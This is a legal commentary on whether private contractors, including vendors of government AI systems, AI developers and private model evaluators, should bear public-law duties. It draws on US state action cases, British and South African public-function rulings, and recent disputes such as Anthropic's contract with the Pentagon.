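The commentary proposes adding a normative element, so that judges would consider whether a task *ought* to carry constitutional duties as well as who has performed it. It borrows from accident law, where someone who owes a "non-delegable" duty may hire a contractor to do the work but stays responsible if the contractor does it badly. Prisons, elections and government-created forums would all count as public functions, whoever ran them. The writer helped MNN's lawyer practise for the Supreme Court hearing but thinks the majority was wrong.

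The commentary adds that the existing test already contains a value judgement. If one city privatises a task that every other city performs itself, and a court holds the contractor to the Constitution, the court is treating the other cities' practice as a reason to discourage privatisation.

But judges would need some way to choose the tasks. A judge who thinks electricity is vital to modern life could revive the argument that failed in *Jackson*, another could reject it, and neither would have much law to rely on. Sotomayor's approach seems easier to apply because she would look for a duty the government already had and a contractor that agreed to carry it out, both of which leave evidence in statutes and contracts. Her approach would cover prison doctors and MNN but not an independent business that provides something important.

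### Private liberty and escape by contract

The majority in *Halleck* defended the narrow test mainly as a protection for private freedom. If opening property to speakers made the owner a state actor, the owner would have to accept every speaker or close the property. If holding a government licence or contract were enough, many businesses would also have constitutional duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged the Court, on behalf of business, to rule this way.

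A narrow test is also predictable. A company that stores furniture or sells electricity can be fairly sure it isn't a state actor without waiting for a judge to weigh many facts, as Douglas would have done.

These are good arguments for protecting the grocer's noticeboard, but they are weaker for MNN, which had little freedom to lose because state rules already required it to show programmes on a first-come, first-served basis. An American Constitution Society essay on *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* objects more generally that free speech law now strongly protects property owners and does much less for people who need someone else's property to speak.

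The main danger of the narrow test is that a government may use a contractor to do what it could not lawfully do itself. Sotomayor wondered whether a state university could hire a non-profit to fund student groups according to their opinions, or whether a city could hand its theatre or parks to a corporation. The majority replied that its decision was limited to the facts of the case, and that a city that ran the channels itself or acquired a property interest in them might still have to obey the First Amendment.

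Kavanaugh also noted that MNN might still be liable under state law or its contracts if it broke the rules for the channels. A legislature can impose duties on contractors directly, including duties the Constitution doesn't impose, such as testing software, without anyone having to prove state action. But this helps little when the government itself is trying to avoid the duty, because it also writes the contract.

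## AI companies that act for the state or in its place

When software that a government bought harms someone, the agency may say that it can't explain the system, and the vendor may say that it isn't the government. Crawford and Schultz call this an accountability gap in *AI Systems as State Actors* (Columbia Law Review, 2019). They summarize the position of many state governments as "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand". They propose that courts treat some vendors of government AI as state actors, so that people can sue them for violating the Constitution.

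### Benefits, teaching jobs and sentences

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and needs help with tasks such as bathing. A nurse in Arkansas assessed her needs and decided that she should have 56 hours of paid care a week, the maximum under a Medicaid programme. In 2016 an assessor asked her similar questions and entered her answers into a new computer program, which cut her care to 32 hours without explanation. Hundreds of other disabled people in the state also lost hours. After some of them sued, the courts blocked the program, mainly because the state hadn't given people proper notice or explained how the program worked. The lawyers learned only from reading the code during the lawsuit that the program misjudged the needs of people with conditions such as cerebral palsy.

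Idaho used a formula to set care budgets. In 2016, a federal court found the formula so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, violating their right to due process. The state had also refused to release the manual for a private company's disability scoring tool, which made it very hard for patients to prepare an appeal. The court held that when the state notifies someone of a budget cut, it must give the reasons.

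The Houston school district judged its teachers partly by a score from SAS Institute, a software company, which compared their students' results with those of classrooms across Texas. SAS treated its methods as trade secrets. It eventually let one expert for the teachers examine the system, but only at SAS's office, on a SAS laptop, with pen and paper for notes. In 2017 a federal court held that teachers who couldn't check their scores might lose their jobs by mistake, and it let their due process claim go to trial. The district soon settled and stopped using the software.

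Criminal courts have been more tolerant. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The state's Supreme Court allowed this but required cautions about the score's limits and stressed that a judge may reject any part of the assessment. A juvenile judge in Washington, D.C., refused to admit a violence risk score because nobody had properly validated it. That ruling did not stop other judges, even in the same court, from using the tool.

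None of these cases put the maker of the software on trial.

### The case that named the vendors

In 2013, Michigan launched a $47 million system called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. When it found a discrepancy in someone's records, it sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. Many questionnaires never arrived, and others went to accounts that people had stopped using. The system treated silence, or a single "yes", as proof of deliberate fraud. The state then demanded the money back with penalties and interest, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. The head of a law clinic for unemployed people told state senators that 93% of more than 22,000 fraud findings were wrong.

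One lawsuit made the state suspend its collections. A second, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, also named three companies that had worked on the system. In 2018 the trial court let constitutional claims against the companies proceed. FAST Enterprises did not dispute that it was a state actor. CSG Government Solutions allegedly ran the project office with managerial authority over the whole project. SAS argued that it only supplied software as an independent contractor, but its contract also required it to configure, test, repair and maintain its part of the system.

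*Cahoo* is the best support for Crawford and Schultz's proposal, though it is limited. The trial court assumed the allegations were true, as Judge Lin did in Workday's case, and an appeals court upheld its decision only in part in 2019. The trial court also described running unemployment benefits as a power traditionally and exclusively reserved to the state, but it wrote that before *Halleck*, and a later court might be harder to persuade. The Supreme Court had already decided in 1999 that private insurers weren't state actors when they withheld payment for injured workers' treatment.

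Mobley's claim against Workday got past the same early stage without relying on the Constitution, because the employment statutes cover an employer's agents. Someone who loses a public benefit has no equivalent statute unless a legislature passes one.

### Whether advice counts as performing the function

Crawford and Schultz distinguish supplying a tool from making a decision. A company that sells a prison hospital an X-ray machine isn't doing the state's work, but Dr Atkins was when he decided whether a prisoner needed surgery. They treat a vendor like the doctor if its AI supplies the "core logic" of a government decision. They also read *West* to mean that a function is exclusive if the person affected can't get the service anywhere else, even if many companies offer it to other people. West couldn't choose another doctor, and Dobbs couldn't choose another benefits office.

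That reading is generous, since the majority in *Halleck* limited *West* to duties that the Constitution places on government. The Constitution doesn't entitle anyone to 56 hours of care, but it does require a state that has granted those hours to follow a fair procedure before taking them away. *West* might therefore apply to a vendor whose system replaces that procedure, as MiDAS did, but not to one whose system only calculates how much care a new applicant gets.

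How much the official relies on the output matters too. The doctors in *Blum*, the nursing home case, made their own decisions, while the assessor in Arkansas had no power to change the program's answer. A judge given a sentencing score keeps the final say, at least on paper, and Crawford and Schultz accept that their argument is weaker in such cases. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool that rates the danger to a child from 1 to 20. Whether it only advises them depends on how often they depart from a high score, which a court could find out from the agency's records.

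The compulsion test fits these cases less well. Houston supplied the test scores, and a federal funding programme worth $4.35 billion required this type of evaluation, but the teachers' complaint was about a secret calculation that SAS had designed. The Michigan plaintiffs alleged both that the state had strongly encouraged CSG and that it had given CSG control of the project. The second allegation makes it harder to attribute CSG's choices to the state.

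Joint action is the easiest of the three to prove because contracts record who did what, but it favours vendors that do less. SAS was exposed to liability because it had agreed to test its software and fix defects. A company that delivered the same software and never checked it again would have a better defence, even though the people whose claims the software processed would be at greater risk.

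Crawford and Schultz would not treat vendors of general-purpose software, or even general-purpose AI, as state actors. In 2019 this excluded few systems that made decisions about people. Today an agency can turn a general model into a benefits assessor with a page of instructions. A contractor that writes the page might be a state actor, but if the agency's own staff write it, no vendor would be, even if a harmful tendency came from the model.

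### Whether suing the agency is enough

The plaintiffs in Arkansas, Idaho and Houston did well by suing only the public body. An agency that loses can stop using the system, demand a repair or find another vendor, so courts may not need to involve the company.

Crawford and Schultz reply that the agency often doesn't know what went wrong. Nobody at the Houston district, for example, could explain the scores. A court also can't order a company to fix its product if the company isn't part of the case. And vendors reuse systems across states, sometimes applying one state's historical data to another state's population, so a victory in Arkansas doesn't protect people in the next state that buys the program.

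Their point about secrecy is weaker than it looks, because courts can order third parties to produce evidence. The teachers got some access to SAS's system without suing SAS, although on poor terms. The better argument is about compensation, because Section 1983 doesn't allow damages against a state agency. A person who has already lost wages or a tax refund may get only an order governing the agency's future conduct. In *Cahoo*, the court dismissed every state-law claim against CSG and SAS, so they could be held liable only under the Constitution.

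Even so, a constitutional claim against a vendor wouldn't cover many ordinary errors, because carelessness isn't enough under *Daniels v. Williams*. If a programmer made an honest mistake about cerebral palsy, Dobbs could object that nobody explained the cut, but she would probably need another law to recover anything for the mistake itself. Only the agency can give her a hearing or restore her hours, so a suit against the vendor could add to a suit against the agency but couldn't replace it.

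### Anthropic's limits on military use

Some AI companies affect public decisions that no one delegated to them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred the military from using its model, Claude, to run lethal autonomous weapons or spy on Americans en masse.

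Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 that its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the new wording, and that the company refused. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

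The department relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Lin, who is also hearing Mobley's case, ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the department had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair procedure. She noted that officials had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which didn't fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

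On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found ample support for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

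These rulings concern how the government may punish a supplier. They don't settle who should decide what the military does with AI.

Anthropic argues that a seller may choose what it sells, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could just not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government answers that a supplier can't keep a veto over operations. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Thayer's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) is narrower. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of mission-critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses.

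Others support Anthropic's limits but think the company shouldn't be the one to set them. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, calls the designation an abuse of power and accepts that Anthropic had a legal right to its terms, but he objects that nobody elected its board. He argues that a new chief executive could drop the limits, that Anthropic probably can't see how the department uses Claude on some classified systems, and that judges would be reluctant to enforce a contract against a president during a military operation. He also thinks that private limits reduce the pressure on Congress to act. Sylvain (2026), a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, similarly asks in *I’ve been studying Big Tech for a long time* why anyone should trust a company that could change its position at any time.

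Gantt is right that a contract is a weak protection, but that isn't a reason for the vendor to drop its limits while Congress does nothing, since Congress can legislate regardless of what the contract says. He also overstates Anthropic's power when he compares its terms to a decision about what the military may do, because the terms covered one company's model and the department could buy another. The comparison gets stronger as the government becomes more dependent on a supplier, since a refusal by a supplier that nobody can replace is much closer to a public decision. Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon have all built Claude into products that federal agencies use.

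State action doctrine is of little use here. Waging war is among the most exclusive government functions, so a company that chose targets for the military might meet the public function test. But Anthropic was refusing such work, and deciding what to sell isn't a government function. If the department had forced the company to drop its limits, a court could find compulsion, and if the company's staff then helped to run a surveillance programme, the court could also find joint action. Neither finding would add much, because the Constitution already binds the department when it spies on Americans.

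Victims would also struggle to collect damages from the company. Section 1983 doesn't cover federal contractors, and in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to let a prisoner bring a similar constitutional claim against a company that ran a halfway house for the federal government.

The deeper problem is the word "lawful", because the two sides disagreed about surveillance and weapons that current law may well permit. Applying existing constitutional limits to one more defendant can't create new ones. Treating Anthropic as the state could even weaken the company's position, because its free speech claim depends on being a private party with rights against the government.

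### Encryption weaknesses that two companies withheld

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They don't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

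The public had learned of the problem only three days earlier. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to the newer standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. The administration asked the laboratories to pause this research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

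There are good reasons for the secrecy, since publishing the method could help thieves and foreign governments before banks and hospitals had replaced the weak algorithms. But for months, a few companies and officials decided what everyone else who relied on those algorithms could know. Engineers still can't tell from the statement which of their systems to fix first.

A court would probably find that deciding when to publish security flaws does not meet the public function test. Governments do keep flaws secret, but academics and companies have always had to decide when to publish the ones they find, so the task has never belonged exclusively to the state.

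The compulsion test would depend on how hard officials pressed the companies. Compulsion would be hard to prove because the companies had their own reasons to keep the methods secret. The joint action test looks more promising, given the close consultation and the coordinated statements on December 5. One US official told Caputo and colleagues that terrible outcomes were less likely "as long as the private sector and the government work together".

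If a court did find state action, a researcher whom officials had stopped from publishing might have a free speech claim, though most likely against the officials. A hospital that wasn't warned and kept using a weak algorithm through the autumn would probably have no constitutional claim, because the Constitution generally doesn't require the government to warn people about dangers it didn't create.

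It would also be useless against a third laboratory that found the same weakness and told nobody. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports of serious incidents, but discovering a flaw in someone else's mathematics probably doesn't count as one.

### Procurement terms, statutes and disclosure duties

Crawford and Schultz accept that there would be less need to treat vendors as state actors if regulators or injured people could act against them under other laws. When an agency buys software, the purchase contract is the quickest substitute. An agency could refuse to buy a benefits system unless the vendor tests it on the state's own population, supplies a reason for each result and lets claimants' experts inspect the code. OMB's memoranda already use federal purchasing to impose some duties of this kind. A contract can also be specific to the task, and it works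 as well for a three-person vendor as for Microsoft.

But a contract normally binds only the people who signed it. A promise to test the software would have been little use to Dobbs unless the contract also gave claimants a right to enforce it. The buyer may not want strict terms either. Arkansas adopted its program to save money, and the Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove limits. Goodwin and Salem add that buying software involves much less public scrutiny than making a regulation, for which an agency usually has to publish a draft and consider comments. As officials hand more decisions to AI, the settings in a contract can become the real policy without any debate.

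A statute can bind every vendor and remain in force after officials who would rather ignore it have left. Goodwin and Salem suggest that Congress bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or require the department to certify that it doesn't use AI for them. They cite Section 889 of a 2019 defence law, which restricts federal purchases from certain Chinese companies. Agencies then turned that section into detailed rules. States can also legislate for their own systems. Idaho now requires the risk assessment tools that courts use before trial to be transparent and open to public inspection, so no one has to sue the vendor to overcome trade secrecy.

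But legislatures are slow. Gantt himself notes that Congress passed its 1978 law on intelligence surveillance only after investigators had exposed years of abuse. If a use of AI is already technically possible, a contract term may be the only limit on it until a law passes, which is a good argument for letting vendors insist on one.

Disclosure duties could make such terms less objectionable. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's limits, voters might never have learned of them, or of a later contract that removed them. A law could require agencies to publish the use restrictions in their AI contracts, with exceptions for classified details. At present, even the government's general approach can be hard to see. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explains that the administration still hadn't published its framework for advanced models in mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell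 which models it covered.

Cryptographic findings need a different disclosure duty, because there is no purchase to attach conditions to and immediate publication could be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings promptly, but the Director of National Intelligence could cite only the voluntary White House Accord as the source of their commitment to act responsibly. A statute could require anyone who finds a serious weakness in widely used cryptography to report it confidentially within days. It could also set a deadline for officials to either tell the public which algorithms are affected or justify further delay to a court or congressional committee.

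The duty to report a weakness should depend on what was found rather than on the finder's revenue or training compute, because a university group with a rented model could find the next one. Legislators would have to choose carefully who receives the report. The NSA has the expertise, but it also collects foreign intelligence and may want to keep a weakness secret for its own use, so the report should also go to a civilian cybersecurity agency.

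## How other legal systems identify a public function

American courts mostly treat a function as public only if the government alone has traditionally performed it. In Britain and South Africa, a private company can owe public duties for work that many other companies also do. International law also has a test for private bodies that use government power, but it makes only the state responsible for what they do.

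### Core and hybrid authorities in Britain

Section 6 of the UK's *Human Rights Act 1998* prohibits public authorities from violating rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that includes protections such as respect for privacy and home life and a ban on inhuman treatment. Section 6(3)(b) defines "public authority" to include "any person certain of whose functions are functions of a public nature". The Act covers failures to act as well as actions, but it exempts such a person when "the nature of the act is private".

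Under the UK's Human Rights Act, judges distinguish "core" authorities, such as the police and local councils, from "hybrid" ones, which are private bodies with some public functions. A core authority must respect Convention rights in everything it does, but a hybrid authority must do so only in its public work. *Hybrid public bodies*, by the British Institute of Human Rights, gives the example of a company that runs prisons and also sells private security services. The Act applies only to the company's work in prisons.

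Unlike a core authority, a hybrid authority can also have Convention rights of its own, such as freedom of expression. A British court could therefore hold a company such as Anthropic to public duties in one part of its business and still protect its speech.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, first considered hybrid authorities in *Parochial Church Council v Wallbank* (2003), known as *Aston Cantlow*. Mr and Mrs Wallbank owned former church land, and an ancient rule made its owners pay for repairs to part of the parish church. When the church council sent them a bill for almost £100,000, they argued that the council was a public authority and had violated their property rights. They lost, partly because the council had no connection to central or local government.

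Lord Nicholls wrote that no single test could identify a public function. He listed four factors: how far the body receives public money for the work, uses statutory powers, takes the place of central or local government, and provides a public service. He also wanted courts to interpret "public function" broadly. But he didn't explain how to weigh the factors, and four years later the court divided over how to do so.

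### The care home case

YL, an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, lived in a nursing home owned by Southern Cross, a company with about 29,000 care home beds. Birmingham City Council had arranged her place and paid most of her fees. Councils funded 60 of the home's 72 residents. In June 2006, after a dispute about her family's behaviour on visits, the company gave her 28 days' notice to leave.

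In *YL v Birmingham City Council and others* (2007), a private care home company wanted to remove a resident whom the council had placed there. Her lawyers argued that this violated her right to respect for her home under the Human Rights Act 1998. The company later withdrew its demand, but the judges still had to decide whether the Act applied to it, which depended on whether it was performing a public function. They held by three to two that it was not.

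Lord Mance, in the majority, stressed that the law required the council to arrange care, not to provide it. In his view, the council had bought a service from Southern Cross to help it meet that duty, rather than delegating the duty to the company. He compared a firm that a council hires to enforce traffic law on a public road with the same firm enforcing a landowner's parking rules. The work may look identical, but the firm uses the state's power only on the public road.

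Lord Scott worried that if the care home had a public function, so might a contractor who supplies lifeguards for a council swimming pool. Lord Neuberger reasoned similarly that the Ministry of Defence performs a public function when it orders military equipment, but the manufacturer doesn't perform one by making it. He also gave particular weight to the care home company's lack of coercive powers over residents.

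Baroness Hale, dissenting, would have asked whether the state had taken responsibility for the task in the public interest and would pay for it if necessary. She called the distinction between arranging care and meeting people's needs "artificial and legalistic". It didn't matter to her that other people buy care privately, because people also buy private medical treatment, yet the National Health Service still performs a public function. She answered part of Lord Scott's concern by distinguishing services to individual members of the public from supplies such as a care home's laundry. Lord Bingham, the other dissenter, thought Parliament had written section 6(3)(b) for exactly this kind of case.

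The dissenters' reading fits the Act's history better. A 1997 government white paper gave privatised utilities as an example of companies the Act would cover when performing public functions. The US Supreme Court had reached nearly the opposite result for Catherine Jackson's electricity company. But the majority's concern about contractors was reasonable, and Lord Neuberger admitted that any reasoned interpretation risked "circularity, preconception and arbitrariness".

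YL still had her Convention rights against the council, and the council's contract required Southern Cross to respect them too. Her own agreement with the company included that term, so Lord Scott thought she could sue for breach of contract. That claim depended on the council having asked for the term.

### Parliament's answer

Parliament reversed the result the following year. Under section 145 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008, a care home that provides nursing or personal care under specified arrangements with public authorities counts as performing a public function.

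Parliament later repealed that section, as Mental Health Law Online's *YL v Birmingham City Council [2007] UKHL 27* notes, and the current rule is in section 73 of the *Care Act 2014*. It applies throughout the UK and also covers registered providers of personal care in people's own homes. The rule applies only if a public authority arranges the care or pays for at least part of it under one of the listed laws.

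When Parliament debated the 2014 Act, members of the House of Lords wanted the Human Rights Act to cover all care, including care people buy for themselves. The House of Commons refused because it thought the Human Rights Act should not apply to entirely private arrangements. Two residents in neighbouring rooms can therefore have different rights against the same company, a result Lord Mance had considered undesirable.

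Parliament changed the result for care but not the general test, and later cases are hard to predict. In 2009 a court held that London and Quadrant, a housing association, performed a public function when it ended a social tenancy. But the courts decided that Serco, a company that housed asylum seekers for the government, had not performed a public act when it changed the locks on a woman's home in 2018. Her rights were against the Home Office, the government department that had hired Serco. BIHR's *The Human Rights Act & Outsourcing Public Services* describes growing confusion about who owes these duties, which makes it harder for people to use their rights.

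### The company that had to keep paying grants

South Africa's constitution binds every "organ of state" to its Bill of Rights. The definition includes any institution "performing a public function in terms of any legislation", so a private company can qualify.

In 2012 the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) hired a company, Cash Paymaster Services (CPS), to pay social grants for five years. The tender covered about 15 million people, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's media summary. AllPay, a losing bidder, sued, and in 2013 the court held that SASSA had awarded the contract unlawfully. Cancelling the contract immediately could have stopped the payments, so the court had to decide what should happen in the meantime.

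In *Allpay Consolidated Investment Holdings v Chief Executive Officer* (2014), South Africa's Constitutional Court held that Cash Paymaster Services (CPS) was an organ of state for the purposes of its contract with the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA). This was true whether or not SASSA controlled the company, because paying grants across the country was "fundamentally public in nature". Legislation allowed SASSA to hire someone for the task, and CPS in practice controlled people's access to their grants. Beneficiaries had also come to depend on CPS. The court therefore rejected CPS and SASSA's argument that the company could leave if the contract was invalid, and held that it "cannot simply walk away" before another payment system was working.

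SASSA also remained accountable. CPS had to open its finances to public scrutiny only for the grant business. The court did not want CPS to lose money by continuing, but held that CPS had no right to profit from an unlawful contract.

In November 2015 SASSA told the court that it would pay the grants itself once the contract ended on 31 March 2017. Its staff knew by April 2016 that this was impossible, and CPS told it the next month that extending the contract might be better. SASSA didn't approach the court until 28 February 2017. The Black Sash Trust, a human rights organisation, brought an urgent case, which the court heard on 15 March and decided two days later. By then about 17 million people relied on the grants, according to CALS, the legal centre that worked with the trust.

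Cash Paymaster Services (CPS), the contractor that paid out South Africa's social grants, accepted that its duty to pay them would outlast its contract, but said that only a newly negotiated agreement could set the terms. In *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2017), the Constitutional Court held that the duty now came from the constitution, so the court could set the terms itself. It ordered CPS and the South African Social Security Agency to keep paying the grants for 12 months on the existing terms, with added protection for beneficiaries' personal data. CPS could ask the National Treasury to review the price and had to file audited accounts.

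The court's order seems justified, because so many people's income was at risk and there were two weeks left. But it made a private company work on terms it had not accepted, after a crisis that SASSA had caused, and companies might respond by charging more for public contracts or not bidding at all. The court admitted that its order "pushes at its limits" and was suitable only for exceptional cases. It also agreed with CPS that the duty lasted only while nobody else could make the payments. Planning a handover in the original contract would be much better than relying on such an order.

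South African courts have applied similar reasoning to smaller contracts. Bizcommunity's *PPP parties should learn from current SASSA/CPS saga* cites a case about a company that supplied prepaid electricity meters.

### When the state answers for a private body

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Article 5 covers people and organisations that are not part of the state but have power under its law to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". Their conduct counts as the state's if they are using that power at the time. Examples in the commission's commentary include private security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks.

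The commission did not define "governmental", because societies differ on what counts as governmental. Its commentary suggests considering what the powers are, how the law grants them, what they are for, and how far the body answers to the government for using them. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible for the body's conduct even if the body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

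Under Article 5, the state rather than the company is responsible for the violation, and must stop it and make reparation, for instance by paying compensation. The claimant is often another state, so an injured person usually needs a human rights treaty or a domestic law to bring a claim.

The European Court of Human Rights has held states responsible under the European Convention on Human Rights on several grounds. In *Storck v Germany*, which Baroness Hale discussed in the care home case, the court held Germany responsible after police returned a young woman to a private psychiatric hospital that was detaining her illegally. In a case against the United Kingdom about corporal punishment at an independent school, the court held that a state can't escape its obligations by delegating them to private bodies.

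### The tests compared

| | What counts as the function | Role of a contract or statute | Who bears the duty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A task traditionally and exclusively the government's, or a constitutional duty that a state has handed over | A contract alone is not enough | The private body, alongside the government | Court orders and damages, though Section 1983 doesn't reach federal contractors |
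| United Kingdom | A function "of a public nature", which judges identify from several factors | A contract alone is not enough; statutory powers count heavily; a special statute covers care | The private body in its public work, and often the authority that hired it | Court orders, and damages where a victim needs them |
| South Africa | A public power or function | The function must have a basis in legislation or the constitution, but the company's own role can come from a contract | Both the agency and the company | Any "just and equitable" order, including one to continue the service |
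| Article 5 | "Elements of the governmental authority" | The state's law must give the body its power | The state only | The state must stop the violation and make reparation |

Damages in Britain are meant to give the victim "just satisfaction", a phrase the legal publisher Legal Action Group quotes in discussing care providers.

The British and South African courts disagree most clearly about contracts. In both countries, legislation allowed a public body to hire a private company to do the work. The South African judges treated that as a sufficient legal basis for CPS's public function, while Lord Mance thought it showed that Southern Cross was only a supplier. The facts explain part of the difference, because CPS was the only company able to pay the grants, while Southern Cross had competitors. But the South African approach takes better account of the people who depend on the service,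 since a pensioner who receives no grant is in the same position whether the government or a contractor made the mistake.

None of these decisions involved AI or an automated decision about a person. The AllPay litigation came closest because it partly concerned biometric verification, which confirms identity from physical features such as fingerprints. The tender was invalid partly because SASSA had not told bidders clearly what biometric checks it wanted, and only one bidder reached the second stage.

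The cases still suggest how courts might treat an AI vendor. A company that sells a benefits agency a scoring tool resembles Lord Neuberger's equipment manufacturer, and a British court would probably leave the duty with the agency. If the vendor runs the whole claims system and can stop someone's payments, it looks more like CPS. The South African rulings would be especially useful if an agency had dismissed its caseworkers and the vendor then threatened to switch the system off. They would be harder to use against a developer that only licensed a model to the vendor, since it would have no contract with the agency and might not know about the claims.

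A legislature could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the task, as the UK Parliament did for care. It might provide that any company operating an automated system to decide benefit claims performs a public function if a public body arranges or pays for the work. Lord Mance noted a broader model in the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets a minister extend its disclosure duties to a company that performs public functions or to one that provides, under contract with an authority, a service that is itself the authority's function. With similar wording in an AI law, nobody would have to prove that the vendor's own function was public, though the wording would still need to exclude contractors such as cleaners.

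## When private evaluators do the regulator's work

Governments can also hand private bodies the job of checking whether companies behave safely. In AI policy, the bodies that test models or audit developers are called evaluators, auditors or independent verification organisations, among other names. Their work starts to resemble a regulator's once the law attaches consequences to their findings, for instance by protecting an approved developer from lawsuits.

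Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether every new model could help with biological weapons. An auditor can check the records to see whether the developer ran the tests. Judging whether the tests were good enough takes much more expertise. It also means deciding how much danger is acceptable, which is normally a choice for legislators or officials.

### Certificates and regulatory markets

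*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license several private bodies with technical skill and independence from the industry. Each body would publish its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer under tort law unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw this protection if the developer stopped meeting the standards.

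Developers might all choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove protection from every developer it had certified, including those that had done nothing wrong. But this threat may be too harsh to use. If one body had certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits on the same day. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's long reluctance to designate anyone suggests that officials would delay revoking a licence.

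*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a compulsory scheme. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would compete to turn that outcome into tests and procedures. Developers would have to sign up with one of these regulators and stay in good standing, or face penalties. Hadfield argues that governments can't write such detailed rules because private companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced models, and that a market would attract investors to the problem.

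Relying on private evaluators works best where officials can see the outcome. They can count crashes by self-driving cars and compare them with crashes by human drivers. They can't judge a private evaluator of biological risks that way, because ten years without an attack might mean that its tests were good or that nobody tried.

The market would also be very small. If three private regulators shared five leading developers, at least one regulator would have at most one of them as a client, and would lose all its income from leading developers if that client left. Hadfield wants rules that make switching easy, which would help competition but also give clients more power over their regulators.

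Both proposals have links to the industry. Hadfield developed regulatory markets with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Ball now works at OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). These links are a reason to look closely at how each scheme would keep evaluators independent, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

### Verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the two jobs to different outsiders. A large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor needs no licence, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer may restrict note-taking and make the auditor work on site, much as SAS did with the Houston teachers' expert.

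The very largest developers must also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This organisation judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private body might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against the chance of a pandemic. It proposes its own methods for doing so when it applies for a licence.

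The organisation must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the organisation has another seven days to say whether that is enough. The bill's section on verification doesn't itself order the developer to adopt the recommendations.

The organisation must, however, refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, provisionally for up to 45 days and by a final order for up to 90. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

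The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this division because it uses the industry's specialists and leaves the department to set licensing criteria and step in when a risk is imminent. But the bill's duty to hire a specialist organisation begins no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client, so it will never begin if no applicant is independent and skilled enough.

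### Registered evaluators, hired auditors and government testers

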